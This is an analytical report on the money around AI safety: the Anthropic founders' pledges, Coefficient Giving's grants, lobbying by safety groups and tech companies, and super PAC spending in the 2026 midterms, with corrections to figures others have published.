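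A 1.8 percent stake in a $380 billion company is worth $6.84 billion, and 80 percent of that is $5.47 billion. For seven founders, the total is $38.3 billion. Transformer got $37.8 billion because it put each founder's pledge at "roughly $5.4b".

The Bull Moose Project published the same figure, rounded the same way, about six weeks later, so it probably got the number from Transformer or from someone else who had used it. If so, most of the total in a report attacking Coefficient Giving came from a publication that Coefficient Giving funds.

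On these assumptions, each $100 billion added to Anthropic's valuation adds about $10 billion to the pledges. By June the valuation had reached $965 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (2026). That made the pledges worth about $97 billion, so the same method would have given a "$103 billion machine" even if no charity had received another dollar. These figures slightly overstate the increase, because selling new shares to investors reduces each founder's percentage stake. If the valuation instead fell to $190 billion, half its February level, the pledges would be worth $19 billion.

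A stock-market listing gives the shares a public price and makes them much easier to sell, although company insiders usually have to wait several months after the listing to sell theirs. It doesn't show when the founders will give the money away.

The pledges have no deadline, don't specify a cause, and depend on the founders keeping their word. Transformer notes that the Giving What We Can pledge, which Dario Amodei and several colleagues have signed, isn't legally binding, and nothing suggests the 80 percent pledge is any stricter. David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first, but he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually.

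Some of the money could well go to AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, has written that the company's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might review its safety work. But METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Transformer also expects little of the money to reach groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, so the groups with the bleakest message may gain the least.

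Other money could go to political campaigns or to malaria prevention, especially if the founders follow GiveWell's advice. The Bull Moose Project calls all of it "politically aligned philanthropic capital", but that is a guess about what the seven founders will do with their fortunes.

The $37.8 billion is also an incomplete forecast of giving by people who own shares in AI companies. It leaves out Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic and the company's other employees, who got the chance in February to sell up to $6 billion of shares. Moskovitz told Bordelon in 2023 that any returns from that stake would go back into his philanthropic work. Pirate Wires (2026) gives a higher estimate, well over $100 billion, partly because it includes shares in OpenAI.

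The Bull Moose Project's $37.8 billion figure is easy to confuse with a forecast by Nan Ransohoff, who built up the climate programme at the payments company Stripe. She projected that people enriched by AI could give away about $37 billion a year. Her projection covers many donors and all causes, while the Bull Moose Project's figure is the total value of seven people's pledges, which they could take decades to pay.

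A news story shows how such a forecast can turn into a claim about AI safety. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes the listings of AI companies as a source of money for the field. Its summary line mentions Coefficient Giving and then says "Its next $40bn a year depends on two listings." Taken literally, this means Coefficient would soon give away 20 times as much each year as the $2 billion Smith expected from it in 2026. Even if AI wealth does produce $40 billion a year in donations, Coefficient may handle only a small part of it, and AI safety may receive even less.

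### How did the New York Post use the report?

The description of the money had already changed before the Post published its story. Coefficient Giving's grants make up about two-thirds of the $5.9 billion in the report's summary, and political donations about a tenth. But *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence* quotes the group's president, Aiden Buzzetti, as saying that effective-altruist groups had spent $6 billion "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". That can't be right if the money includes bed nets and animal shelters. He also described the groups as "backed by Anthropic", although Coefficient began making grants several years before Anthropic was founded.

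The Post then attributed the $5.9 billion to "doomers". In the passage Pixel Envy quotes, the Post names Coefficient Giving as the centre of the network but doesn't mention the funder's grants for global health or animal welfare. It also describes the $611 million as donations to candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organisations. Either the report's "political giving" includes some charitable grants, or the Post confused political donations with charitable grants.

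The report's best-known percentage changed as well. There are three versions of it:

| Source | What the 99.8 percent describes |
|---|---|
| Report summary | Share of the $611 million that went to Democrats |
| Buzzetti | Share of political donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees that went to Democrats |
| New York Post, in Pixel Envy | Share of the candidates receiving money who were Democrats |

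All three could be true only by coincidence. In the first version, at most about $1.2 million of the $611 million went to anyone other than Democrats.

The Post also quoted Nathan Leamer, executive director of Build American AI, who said the "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" would make America fall behind in the AI race. Pixel Envy criticises the Post for not telling readers who pays for Leamer's group, an offshoot of the industry's super PAC network that, as Axios reported, doesn't have to disclose its donors. Readers needed to know that, because Leamer was the main critic of AI safety money the Post quoted.

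Pixel Envy also found the Bull Moose report hard to follow and its section on links to China weak. It agreed with the report that the two sides were fighting a "proxy war" over AI policy, but said the Bull Moose Project hadn't admitted its own part in it.

The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* said the movement had "poured billions of dollars" into trying to shape the debate about AI, and repeated the $5.9 billion figure as the total for the past six years. The large funders had given at most a third of that amount to AI safety by the end of 2025, so their grants could not have paid for billions of dollars of persuasion about AI.

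### Who is behind the Bull Moose Project?

The Bull Moose Project is a small 501(c)(4). Siviq's *Bull Moose Project Inc* reproduces the group's 2024 tax return, which shows revenue of $120,866 and spending of $104,323. Buzzetti earned $30,000 as the group's president. The return lists its address as 300 Independence Avenue in Washington. According to Pixel Envy, the group shares an address and has financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which a former Trump chief of staff oversees. Trump gave the institute $1 million.

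The Bull Moose Project's published return omits its donors' names, as the law allows. The group attacks "dark money" in its report, so the same complaint applies to it. But there is no evidence that the AI industry paid for the report. The 2024 return covers a period more than a year before the report came out, and the group has also criticised large technology companies, including Google. It does agree with Build American AI that federal AI rules should override state ones.

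These ties are a good reason to check the group's arithmetic, but they don't make it wrong, and several of the report's points are valid. Moskovitz's political giving is as one-sided as the report says, with $135 million for Democrats and nothing for Republicans. Given that record, a Republican official could reasonably doubt a donor's claim to be nonpartisan, even if the donor's grants go to researchers of every political view.

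The report is also right that effective altruism and Anthropic have close ties. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective-altruist conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. These ties help explain why the Bull Moose Project put the donors and the company in one network, but they don't show that the two share a budget or that Anthropic's founders will give their money where Moskovitz does.

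Its strongest point is the amount of money that may be coming. If a tenth of the $37.8 billion went to AI safety, the field would get about $3.8 billion, at least twice what the large funders had given it by the end of 2025. At the June valuation, a tenth would be nearly $10 billion. Critics who worry about the movement's future influence have a better case than those who treat the pledges as money it already has.

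### The $5.2 billion grant that was $5.2 million

The $5.2 billion figure is a mistake. In October 2023 the conservative magazine The New American summarised Bordelon's report on AI fellows in Washington. It said that the Center for AI Safety, which organised a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, had received a "$5.2 billion grant" from Open Philanthropy the year before, but Bordelon had written $5.2 million.

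Open Philanthropy's own records confirm Bordelon's figure, showing that it recommended a grant of $5,160,000 to the centre for general support in November 2022. The magazine's figure of $5.2 billion was therefore about a thousand times too high. All four of the centre's listed grants from Open Philanthropy add up to about 0.2 percent of that amount.

Checking the donor's wealth would also have caught the mistake. Bordelon reported that Moskovitz was worth nearly $19 billion, so a $5.2 billion grant would have taken more than a quarter of his fortune. The grant would also have been larger than the $3.9 billion that the Bull Moose Project later counted for all of Coefficient Giving's grants.

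The New American openly credited Bordelon's report as its source, so the error was most likely a slip of one word. The magazine doesn't seem to have corrected it. The mistake appears in both the PDF version of the article, by Miguel (2023), and a copy of the web page from November 2025. Other outlets don't appear to have repeated it.

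## How much do AI safety groups spend on lobbying?

The main AI safety groups probably spent between $4 million and $9 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and 2025 combined. That is equal to 1 or 2 percent of the $519 million that one funder, Coefficient Giving, committed to AI safety over the same two years. Supporters of AI safety often reply that the industry spends over $100 million a year on lobbying, which is about right but includes lobbying on much more than AI.

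### What the safety groups report

Most of these groups are new to federal lobbying. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, registered in September 2023. A lobbying firm registered the same month for the American Security Fund, a nonprofit that works on AI safety and biosecurity. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, registered in March 2024. Encode, which campaigns for state and federal AI laws, registered in March 2025.

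| Group | What the records show | Estimate for 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | $2.81m up to early 2026 | $2.81m |
| AI Policy Network | $349,000 in three quarters | $0.47m |
| Future of Life Institute | About $450,000 up to March 2026 | $0.45m |
| American Security Fund | $30,000 in one quarter | $0.24m |
| Encode | $50,000 in one quarter | $0.20m |
| Sum of these five | | $4.2m |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Total spending of $2.39m in 2024, on everything | Up to $4.8m |
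| Sum of all six | | $4.2m to $9.0m |

ARI is the largest confirmed spender. It reported spending $230,000 in the third quarter of 2024 (U.S. Senate, 2024). In 2026 Legis1, a service that tracks lobbying disclosures, put ARI's spending at $2.81 million, which most likely covers the whole period since ARI registered. If the figure covered 2025 alone, the two-year total would rise by less than $1 million. ARI also had outside lobbyists in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation*. If Legis1 added those firms' reports to ARI's own, it counted their fees twice.

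The other estimates fill larger gaps:

- The AI Policy Network, which wants federal testing of advanced AI, spent $124,000 in the third quarter of its first year of lobbying, apparently 2025 (Legis1 gives both this figure and the total so far). The estimate assumes that it spent the same again in the fourth.
- Congress.wiki, a database of lobbying records, gives the total for the Future of Life Institute, which hired the law firm Dentons. Some of that money may fall outside 2024 and 2025.
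- The American Security Fund paid one firm $30,000 in the third quarter of 2025, according to the U.S. Senate (2025). The estimate repeats that amount for eight quarters. The fund had also hired a second firm by then, so its real total may be higher.
- Encode's $50,000 comes from its report for the second quarter of 2025, also published by the U.S. Senate (2025). The estimate repeats it for four quarters.

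Most of the uncertainty comes from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. As a 501(c)(4), it could legally spend its whole budget on lobbying, but it also does policy research and runs workshops. It spent only $139,139 in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, and $2,394,762 in 2024, according to the tax data on Siviq. The high estimate counts all of the 2024 spending as federal lobbying and assumes the same amount for 2025. The fund's budget may have grown again in 2025, but the fund is very unlikely to have spent all of its budget on federal lobbying in either year.

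Several groups are missing from the table. The Alliance for Secure AI Action registered only in October 2025. Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, also lobbies, and ControlAI, a London-based group, campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI. Coefficient Giving has a lobbying arm, which uses a firm called Kyle House Group. According to Legis1, that firm earned $570,000 from 12 clients in one quarter, an average of $47,500 each. If five such groups had each spent as much in 2025 as the AI Policy Network, the high estimate would be $11.3 million.

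### How lobbying compares with grants

The best years to compare are 2024 and 2025, because the figures for both grants and lobbying are complete. In 2023, most of the groups either hadn't registered to lobby or had only just done so. The 2026 figures are incomplete because Coefficient Giving is still making grants and the fourth-quarter lobbying reports aren't due until January 2027.

| 2024 and 2025 combined | Low estimate | High estimate |
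|---|---|---|
| Safety groups' federal lobbying | $4.2m | $9.0m |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments | $519m | $519m |
| Lobbying as a share of commitments | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Grants committed per dollar of lobbying | $124 | $58 |

Including the five extra groups raises the high estimate to 2.2 percent. The ratio is probably falling, since Coefficient expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The groups would have to spend $8 million on lobbying that year to keep the ratio at the low estimate of 0.8 percent.

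The ratio doesn't show what share of Coefficient's grants paid for lobbying, because the groups have other donors and foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying. The grants are also commitments, some of which Coefficient will pay in later years. But the claim that a billion dollars is being spent on lobbying is too high by a factor of roughly 100, and these problems are too small to explain that gap.

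Critics can answer that a small amount of money can still buy good access, because lobbyists who used to work in government can get meetings that a group might not get by spending much more on advertising. One of the two lobbyists on ARI's 2024 report had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar. The other had worked in the White House budget office and had been chief economist of a Senate committee.

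### Did technology companies spend $100 million lobbying on AI?

A newsletter article, *The Influence Machine*, puts 2025 federal lobbying spending by technology companies with large AI businesses at more than $100 million. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) supports that total, counting more than $105 million for 11 large technology companies, but its figure includes lobbying on all subjects, not only AI.

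| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3m | – |
| Amazon | $17.9m | – |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.1m | about $6.5m |
| Microsoft | $9.4m | about $5m |
| Nvidia | $4.9m | – |
| Anthropic | under $3.5m | $3.5m |
| OpenAI | about $1.2m in the first half | $2.2m |

*Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports Bloomberg's 2025 figures for the first five companies. These add up to $71.5 million, so nearly a third of Sludge's total depends on which other companies are included and how they are counted. The 2026 figures come from the Financial Times, as cited in Digi.no's Norwegian news report *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

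Lobbying totals differ even for a single company. Raw Story reports that Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, put Alphabet's 2025 lobbying at $16.6 million, 27 percent above Bloomberg's figure. Issue One may have included subsidiaries or added the reports of outside firms. Its list of eight companies also included Snap and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which had many issues besides AI to lobby on.

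Lobbying reports don't divide these sums by issue, but Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) lists what some of the money was for. In the second quarter of 2025, Amazon spent $4.5 million lobbying on AI, satellite communications, music licensing, taxes, fraud, trade, telehealth and the law on liability for what users post. Meta's $5.8 million covered AI, misinformation, radio spectrum, digital trade and children's safety online. Calling all of this AI lobbying counts issues like music licensing as part of the AI industry's campaign against regulation. The Bull Moose Project made the same kind of mistake about the other side when it counted bed nets as part of an AI machine.

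*The Influence Machine* then compares the $100 million, which covers the companies' lobbying on every subject, with about $5.5 million that the safety side's political committees spent on election campaigns rather than lobbying. On lobbying alone, the 11 companies outspent the safety groups by between 23 and 50 to one, using the groups' yearly average for 2024 and 2025. That ratio still includes the companies' lobbying on every subject.

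### How much of it was about AI?

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their lobbying money goes to AI, though there are a few ways to guess. Congress.wiki divides the amount in each report equally among the issues listed. Encode's $50,000 report lists four (defence, government, law enforcement and science), so each would get $12,500. But the report doesn't show how much time Encode's two lobbyists spent on each issue. Listing many minor issues would also shrink AI's estimated share of a company's total, no matter how much the company lobbied on AI.

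The lists of bills in lobbying reports can be out of date. The American Security Fund's report for the third quarter of 2025 includes the Artificial Intelligence Bug Bounty Act of 2023 and many other bills that expired when the previous Congress ended in January. Some of the safety groups' lobbying also wasn't about catastrophic risks. The same report lists the Kids Online Safety Act, and Encode lobbied on a law against sexual images posted without consent.

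Searching the reports for keywords can also return irrelevant matches. In *Feeling the Elephant*, Hillier searched for lobbying on federal preemption, the idea that a national AI law should override state ones, but almost all the matches from before mid-2025 were about banks and other financial institutions. He still concluded that large technology companies dominate the information reaching congressional staff. He also found steady lobbying by trade groups and Andreessen Horowitz, which a list of technology companies would leave out.

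Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, more than a quarter of the total, reported working on AI in 2025. This headcount is easy to misread because most of them also worked on other issues. A hospital chain's lobbyist who mentioned AI once would count the same as someone at OpenAI who worked on nothing else.

Bloomberg Government tries to count AI lobbying separately. Its *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. That is what outside lobbying firms earned from clients in every sector, including health care, defence and entertainment. The largest technology companies spent millions more on their own staff, according to its *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. The $130 million can't be added to the $105 million, because both may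 include fees that technology companies paid to outside firms. The $130 million may also include fees from safety groups, so it isn't a total for the industry.

AI's share is probably large. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reports that by January 2026, debates about AI had eclipsed the old fights over privacy and social media content. The 11 companies spent about $52 million on AI lobbying in 2025 if it made up half of their lobbying, and $26 million if it made up a quarter.

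If only a tenth of the companies' lobbying spending went to AI, that would still be $10.5 million, more than the high estimate for the six safety groups over two years. The advocates are therefore right that the companies spend more on AI lobbying than the safety groups do. But the companies would be outspending the groups by between two and five to one each year, a far smaller gap than the one implied by the $100 million figure.

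Some of the companies' AI lobbying has nothing to do with safety rules. A company may lobby for data centre permits, government contracts or research money, and it would report that lobbying under AI as well.

### Which side is Anthropic on?

Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic then spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the company spent more in those six months than in all of 2025. That six-month total was also probably more than all the safety groups in the table combined spent in the same period, so the comparison between the two sides depends heavily on which side Anthropic is counted on.

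Commentators disagree about whether Anthropic's political spending belongs with the AI industry's or with the safety groups'. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts Anthropic with OpenAI in "Big AI", a small group of companies and investors buying political influence. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* places Anthropic's political money with the groups that want stronger oversight. Sacks combines the two views in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, where he accuses Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would benefit the company.

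The table shows how much the choice matters, assuming that the safety groups spent money on lobbying in early 2026 at their average rate for 2024 and 2025, which was $1.0 million to $2.2 million per half-year.

| First half of 2026 | OpenAI only as the industry | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft as the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted as industry | Industry ahead by 2.6 to 5.5 times | Industry ahead by 8 to 17 times |
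| Anthropic left out | Between level and industry ahead by 2.1 times | Industry ahead by 6 to 13 times |
| Anthropic counted as safety | Safety side ahead by 2.1 to 2.6 times | Industry ahead by 2.4 to 3 times |

Which side spends more depends on whether Anthropic is counted with the industry or with the safety groups, if the comparison includes only companies that mainly make AI models. If Google and Microsoft are included, the industry spends more either way, but much of those two companies' lobbying is about issues other than AI. The safety groups probably spent more in 2026 than the table assumes, because several had only recently started lobbying. That would narrow any lead the industry has.

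Anthropic's lobbying is hard to classify as safety or industry lobbying from its aims alone. In the second quarter of 2026, it lobbied on issues including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. It also wants faster permits for data centres and more funding for the federal standards agency, according to Legis1. Safety groups would support some of these aims, but faster permits mainly help companies that build AI.

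Lobbyists also don't have to state in these reports which side of an issue they took. Legis1 describes Anthropic as seeking "export flexibility", although the company has publicly argued for tighter controls on sending advanced chips to China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has opposed such controls, so the two companies could list the same bill and want opposite outcomes.

That is a problem for totals that add the companies together. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. In the same article, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, says that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But Anthropic, which supports some regulation, accounted for nearly a third of the three companies'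 spending in the second quarter, and POGO notes that the companies' positions vary.

Anthropic's lobbying is best reported separately from that of nonprofits. The company has a commercial interest in AI that the nonprofits lack, so adding its spending to theirs makes the safety movement look richer than it is. But it is also wrong to count all of its spending as opposition to regulation.

### State and European lobbying

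Federal lobbying totals can miss a lot because they leave out work on state bills. In 2024, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety measures for the most expensive AI models. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Encode's federal records start in March 2025, so they include no lobbying from what was then the most prominent fight over AI safety legislation.

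According to its tax return, the action fund spent $2.39 million in total in 2024, including any work on the California bill, so its state and federal lobbying together can't have cost more than that. ARI and Encode both chose to report using the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definition, which leaves out state lobbying. ProPublica warns that some other organisations wrongly include state lobbying in their federal reports, so a few federal totals may be too high.

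California has its own register, but it doesn't break down lobbying totals by bill either. It therefore doesn't show how much each side spent on SB 1047, which a fair account of the bill would need.

The state fights also make Anthropic harder to classify. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a bill co-sponsored by the safety group Encode. Newsom signed the bill, which was a narrower successor to SB 1047. Anthropic had been more cautious about SB 1047. It asked for changes, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

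European registers are even harder to compare with American ones. The European Union asks companies to estimate what they spend on lobbying its institutions, but it asks nonprofits that don't represent commercial interests for their whole budget. Comparing Meta's entry with a safety group's would therefore mean comparing lobbying costs with a total budget that includes rent, research and salaries.

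Germany's register can mislead in a similar way. It includes the Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which cover the institute's worldwide spending and grants, not just its lobbying in Berlin. Britain's register covers only consultants who lobby ministers and the most senior officials for clients, and it doesn't record spending. It also doesn't list meetings between ControlAI's own staff and members of Parliament.

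### How much do the registers miss?

Lobbying registers leave out most of the safety groups' policy work. Coefficient Giving's policy grants for 2025 totaled perhaps $65 million to $100 million. The safety groups' federal lobbying averaged between $2.1 million and $4.5 million a year, or 2 to 7 percent of those grants. Much of the rest of the grant money funded advice to officials and research papers, and paid staff who never met the legal definition of a lobbyist. Critics who want to count all attempts to influence policy are right that the lobbying total is far too low.

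The AI industry also uses public campaigns, which can stay out of lobbying reports. In April 2026 a marketing agency offered influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI, using scripts from Build American AI. *The Influence Machine* says that the agency looked for creators with left-leaning audiences and that viewers weren't told who was paying.

Trade associations also add to the industry's total, though their members' dues are easy to count twice. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts lobbying spending by 11 companies and their trade associations at $20 million in the first quarter of 2026.

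## How much AI safety money goes into elections?

Super PACs on the AI safety side spent about $44 million on the 2026 midterms by the broadest count, or about $27 million counting only the largest network. The AI industry's main network spent about $36 million, so each side can claim that the other outspent it, depending on which groups it includes.

The broader safety total is roughly five to ten times what the six main safety groups spent on federal lobbying in 2024 and 2025 combined, but it is still small compared with other campaign spending. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) counts $3.2 billion of outside spending in general-election races with a declared winner and $777 million in primaries. The two AI sides together account for about 2 percent of that spending.

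These totals come from filings up to mid-November. Super PACs' post-election reports were due on 3 December and should change the donation totals more than the spending totals, since the groups had already reported large expenditures.

### Public First Action and the newer safety groups

The largest group on the safety side is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) founded by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. It has ties to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC can support either party.

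Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). In April, Carson said the group had more than $50 million in hand, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). By the end of June, the group said it had raised more than $80 million. A quarter of that had arrived in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*.

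The $80 million is the group's own figure, and it covers more than elections. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* finds that the three super PACs spent $26.8 million on campaigns up to 11 November, with $18.9 million from Jobs and Democracy and $7.9 million from Defending Our Values. They gave another $4.3 million to other political committees. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Public First gave $3 million in October to a super PAC backing Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety.

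Spending and gifts together come to $31.1 million, or 39 percent of the $80 million. The rest may have paid for staff, polling and issue advertising, or it may still be in the bank. Describing the whole $80 million as election spending more than doubles the amount in the filings.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on the condition that the group not use it to influence federal elections. The gift may still free other donors' money for candidates, but it doesn't belong in a total of campaign spending.

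The size of Anthropic's support is also uncertain. Axios reported that the company had given nothing more by the time of the $80 million announcement. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) links to a Reuters report of 22 July about a $20 million donation from Anthropic. The report came five months after the first gift, so the donation may be a second one, which would bring the company's total to $40 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to the Public First network.

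Two newer groups entered the campaign in its last months:

- Guardrails Alliance, which has the backing of technology workers, had raised $11.7 million by mid-October between a super PAC and a 501(c)(4). It went after candidates of both parties in competitive districts, according to Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. By then it had spent $1.2 million against candidates supported by the industry's main network.
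- Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending. It won all six races it spent in, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*.

It is debatable whether these two count as AI safety groups. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts them in a separate faction of "AI populists". Tomorrow Together backs candidates who want to regulate data centres as well as AI, and people can object to a data centre's effect on electricity prices without worrying about losing control of AI.

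The best-known total for the safety side is $48 million, from *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 14 October 2026). The total covers spending by safety groups and individual donors on races in both parties. The donors include researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, who gave their own money.

The $48 million is hard to compare with super PAC spending. It includes Guardrails Alliance, but Curi gives only the amount that group had raised, $11.7 million, some of which it may not have spent. It also includes personal donations, which a count of super PACs' spending would leave out. These differences probably explain why Gage's total for safety and populist super PACs three weeks later was lower, at $44.4 million.

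### How $125 million became $75.8 million

Leading the Future, the industry's main network, launched in August 2025 with an announced $100 million or more. Early in 2026, it said that its super PACs and nonprofits had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million in cash, according to NOTUS. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported much lower figures from the super PACs' filings, with $50.8 million in receipts for 2025 and $49.6 million in cash.

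If the whole network had $70 million in cash and the super PACs held $49.6 million of it, the nonprofits held about $20 million of the other $74 million. Another $55 million of the announced sum was not in any account. The super PACs had spent only about $1 million, so either the nonprofits had spent more than $50 million within a few months, or donors had promised much of the money without paying it.

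The network's $125 million most likely included donations that had been promised but not yet made, though the network hasn't confirmed this. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $12.5 million by the end of 2025, and Gage puts each man's eventual total at $25 million, which means they gave another $25 million between them in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million, and he planned to give a second $25 million. These later gifts would add up to $50 million, close to the missing $55 million.

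Brockman withdrew his second gift before paying it, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff, Curi reports. Hashim and Irwin add that another large donor, the investor Ron Conway, regretted giving at all, according to one of his employees.

The network's three super PACs had received $75.8 million by about July, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks technology companies' political money. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave about $75 million of that. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) was still reporting in late June that Leading the Future had raised over $100 million. The network received no new donations in the third quarter, so the mid-October filings still didn't support that figure.

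Transfers between the network's committees cause further confusion. Leading the Future sent $10 million each to its affiliates Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It then had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The three committees together had $51.2 million. Treating the $31.5 million as the whole network's cash would leave out nearly $20 million, and adding the transfers to the $75.8 million would count $20 million twice.

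In mid-October, Hashim and Irwin put the network's spending at $28.4 million and its remaining cash at over $20 million. The Intercept later gave a more exact cash figure of $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). By 11 November, PaidForPolitics put the network's spending at $36.0 million.

| | Announced or promised | Received | Transferred | Spent on races |
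|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's super PACs | $125m, including nonprofits | $75.8m by about July | $20m to its own affiliates | $36.0m |
| Brockman's second gift | $25m | None | – | – |
| Public First Action | Over $80m raised, by its own account | Not public | At least $5.5m to its super PACs by spring | – |
| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action | $20m | $20m | – | None allowed on federal elections |
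| Public First's super PACs | – | $9.2m by about July | $4.3m to other committees | $26.8m |
| Guardrails Alliance | – | $11.7m, including its nonprofit | – | At least $1.2m |
| Tomorrow Together | $4m of spending | – | – | Up to $4m by mid-October |

By about July, Public First's super PACs had spent $20.8 million, more than double the $9.2 million they had reported receiving. This is probably because large expenditures reach the public record sooner than donations do, so reported spending runs ahead of reported receipts during a busy primary season. The $9.2 million therefore doesn't show that the network was short of money.

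The columns also can't be added together. *Tech Influence Watch*, Citation Needed's tracker, lists three headline figures for the AI and cryptocurrency industries: $444.8 million in contributions, $351.4 million in committees' accounts and $131.3 million spent on elections. White warns there that these are the same money at three stages, so adding them to get $928 million would count money more than once.

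### Who outspent whom?

Public First Action says its opponents are "trying to buy" the election, and several safety donors told reporters that they gave because of Leading the Future's size. Their fears were reasonable in early 2026. Leading the Future started the year with almost $50 million in its super PACs' accounts. Its affiliate American Mission accounted for more than three quarters of AI-related PAC spending in Texas's congressional races through mid-March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

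The balance had changed by the summer. In late June, Fortune (2026) cited figures from Transformer that showed the safety side ahead. But an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website, which compared only the two main networks through June, showed the industry ahead.

| Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Industry side | Safety side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | Texas congressional races | Over 75% | Under 25% |
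| Late June | All AI super PACs tracked by Transformer | $22m | Nearly $28m |
| End of June | The two main networks | Over $24m | $20m |
| 6 November | All AI super PACs tracked by Transformer | $27.9m, probably too low | $44.4m |
| 11 November | The two main networks | $36.0m | $26.8m |

Leading the Future outspent Public First in both comparisons of the main networks, but the safety side was ahead whenever the count included its smaller allies. By November, those allies, including the populist groups, accounted for much of its lead.

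Gage took the industry's total of $27.9 million on 6 November from Transformer's tracker, and it is almost certainly too low. Hashim and Irwin of Transformer had already reported $28.4 million three weeks earlier, and a running total shouldn't fall. PaidForPolitics divides the network's spending into $27.9 million supporting candidates and $8.2 million opposing them. The first figure matches the tracker's, so Gage's total probably omits the money spent opposing candidates.

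Including that money reduces the safety side's lead in early November from about 1.6 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. The $44.4 million may leave out similar spending. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together spent money on defeating their opponents, so the full safety total might be several million dollars higher.

All $8.2 million of the attack money went against one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First's super PACs spent $15.0 million supporting him. Sledge puts the two networks' total spending on the race at $21.3 million, about $2 million lower, and the reason for the difference isn't clear. On PaidForPolitics' figures, Bores's supporters outspent the industry by nearly two to one, and he still lost in June.

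The winner, Micah Lasher, has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, so the industry gained little from the result.

The safety side's complaint is stronger if it is about money held in reserve. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he gave because politicians might stay silent if a rich group could attack them. An unspent $50 million can have that effect, and an announced $125 million could too, even if much of the money never arrives, because a nervous candidate can't tell which donors will pay. The filings don't show this fear, so it has to be judged by how candidates behave.

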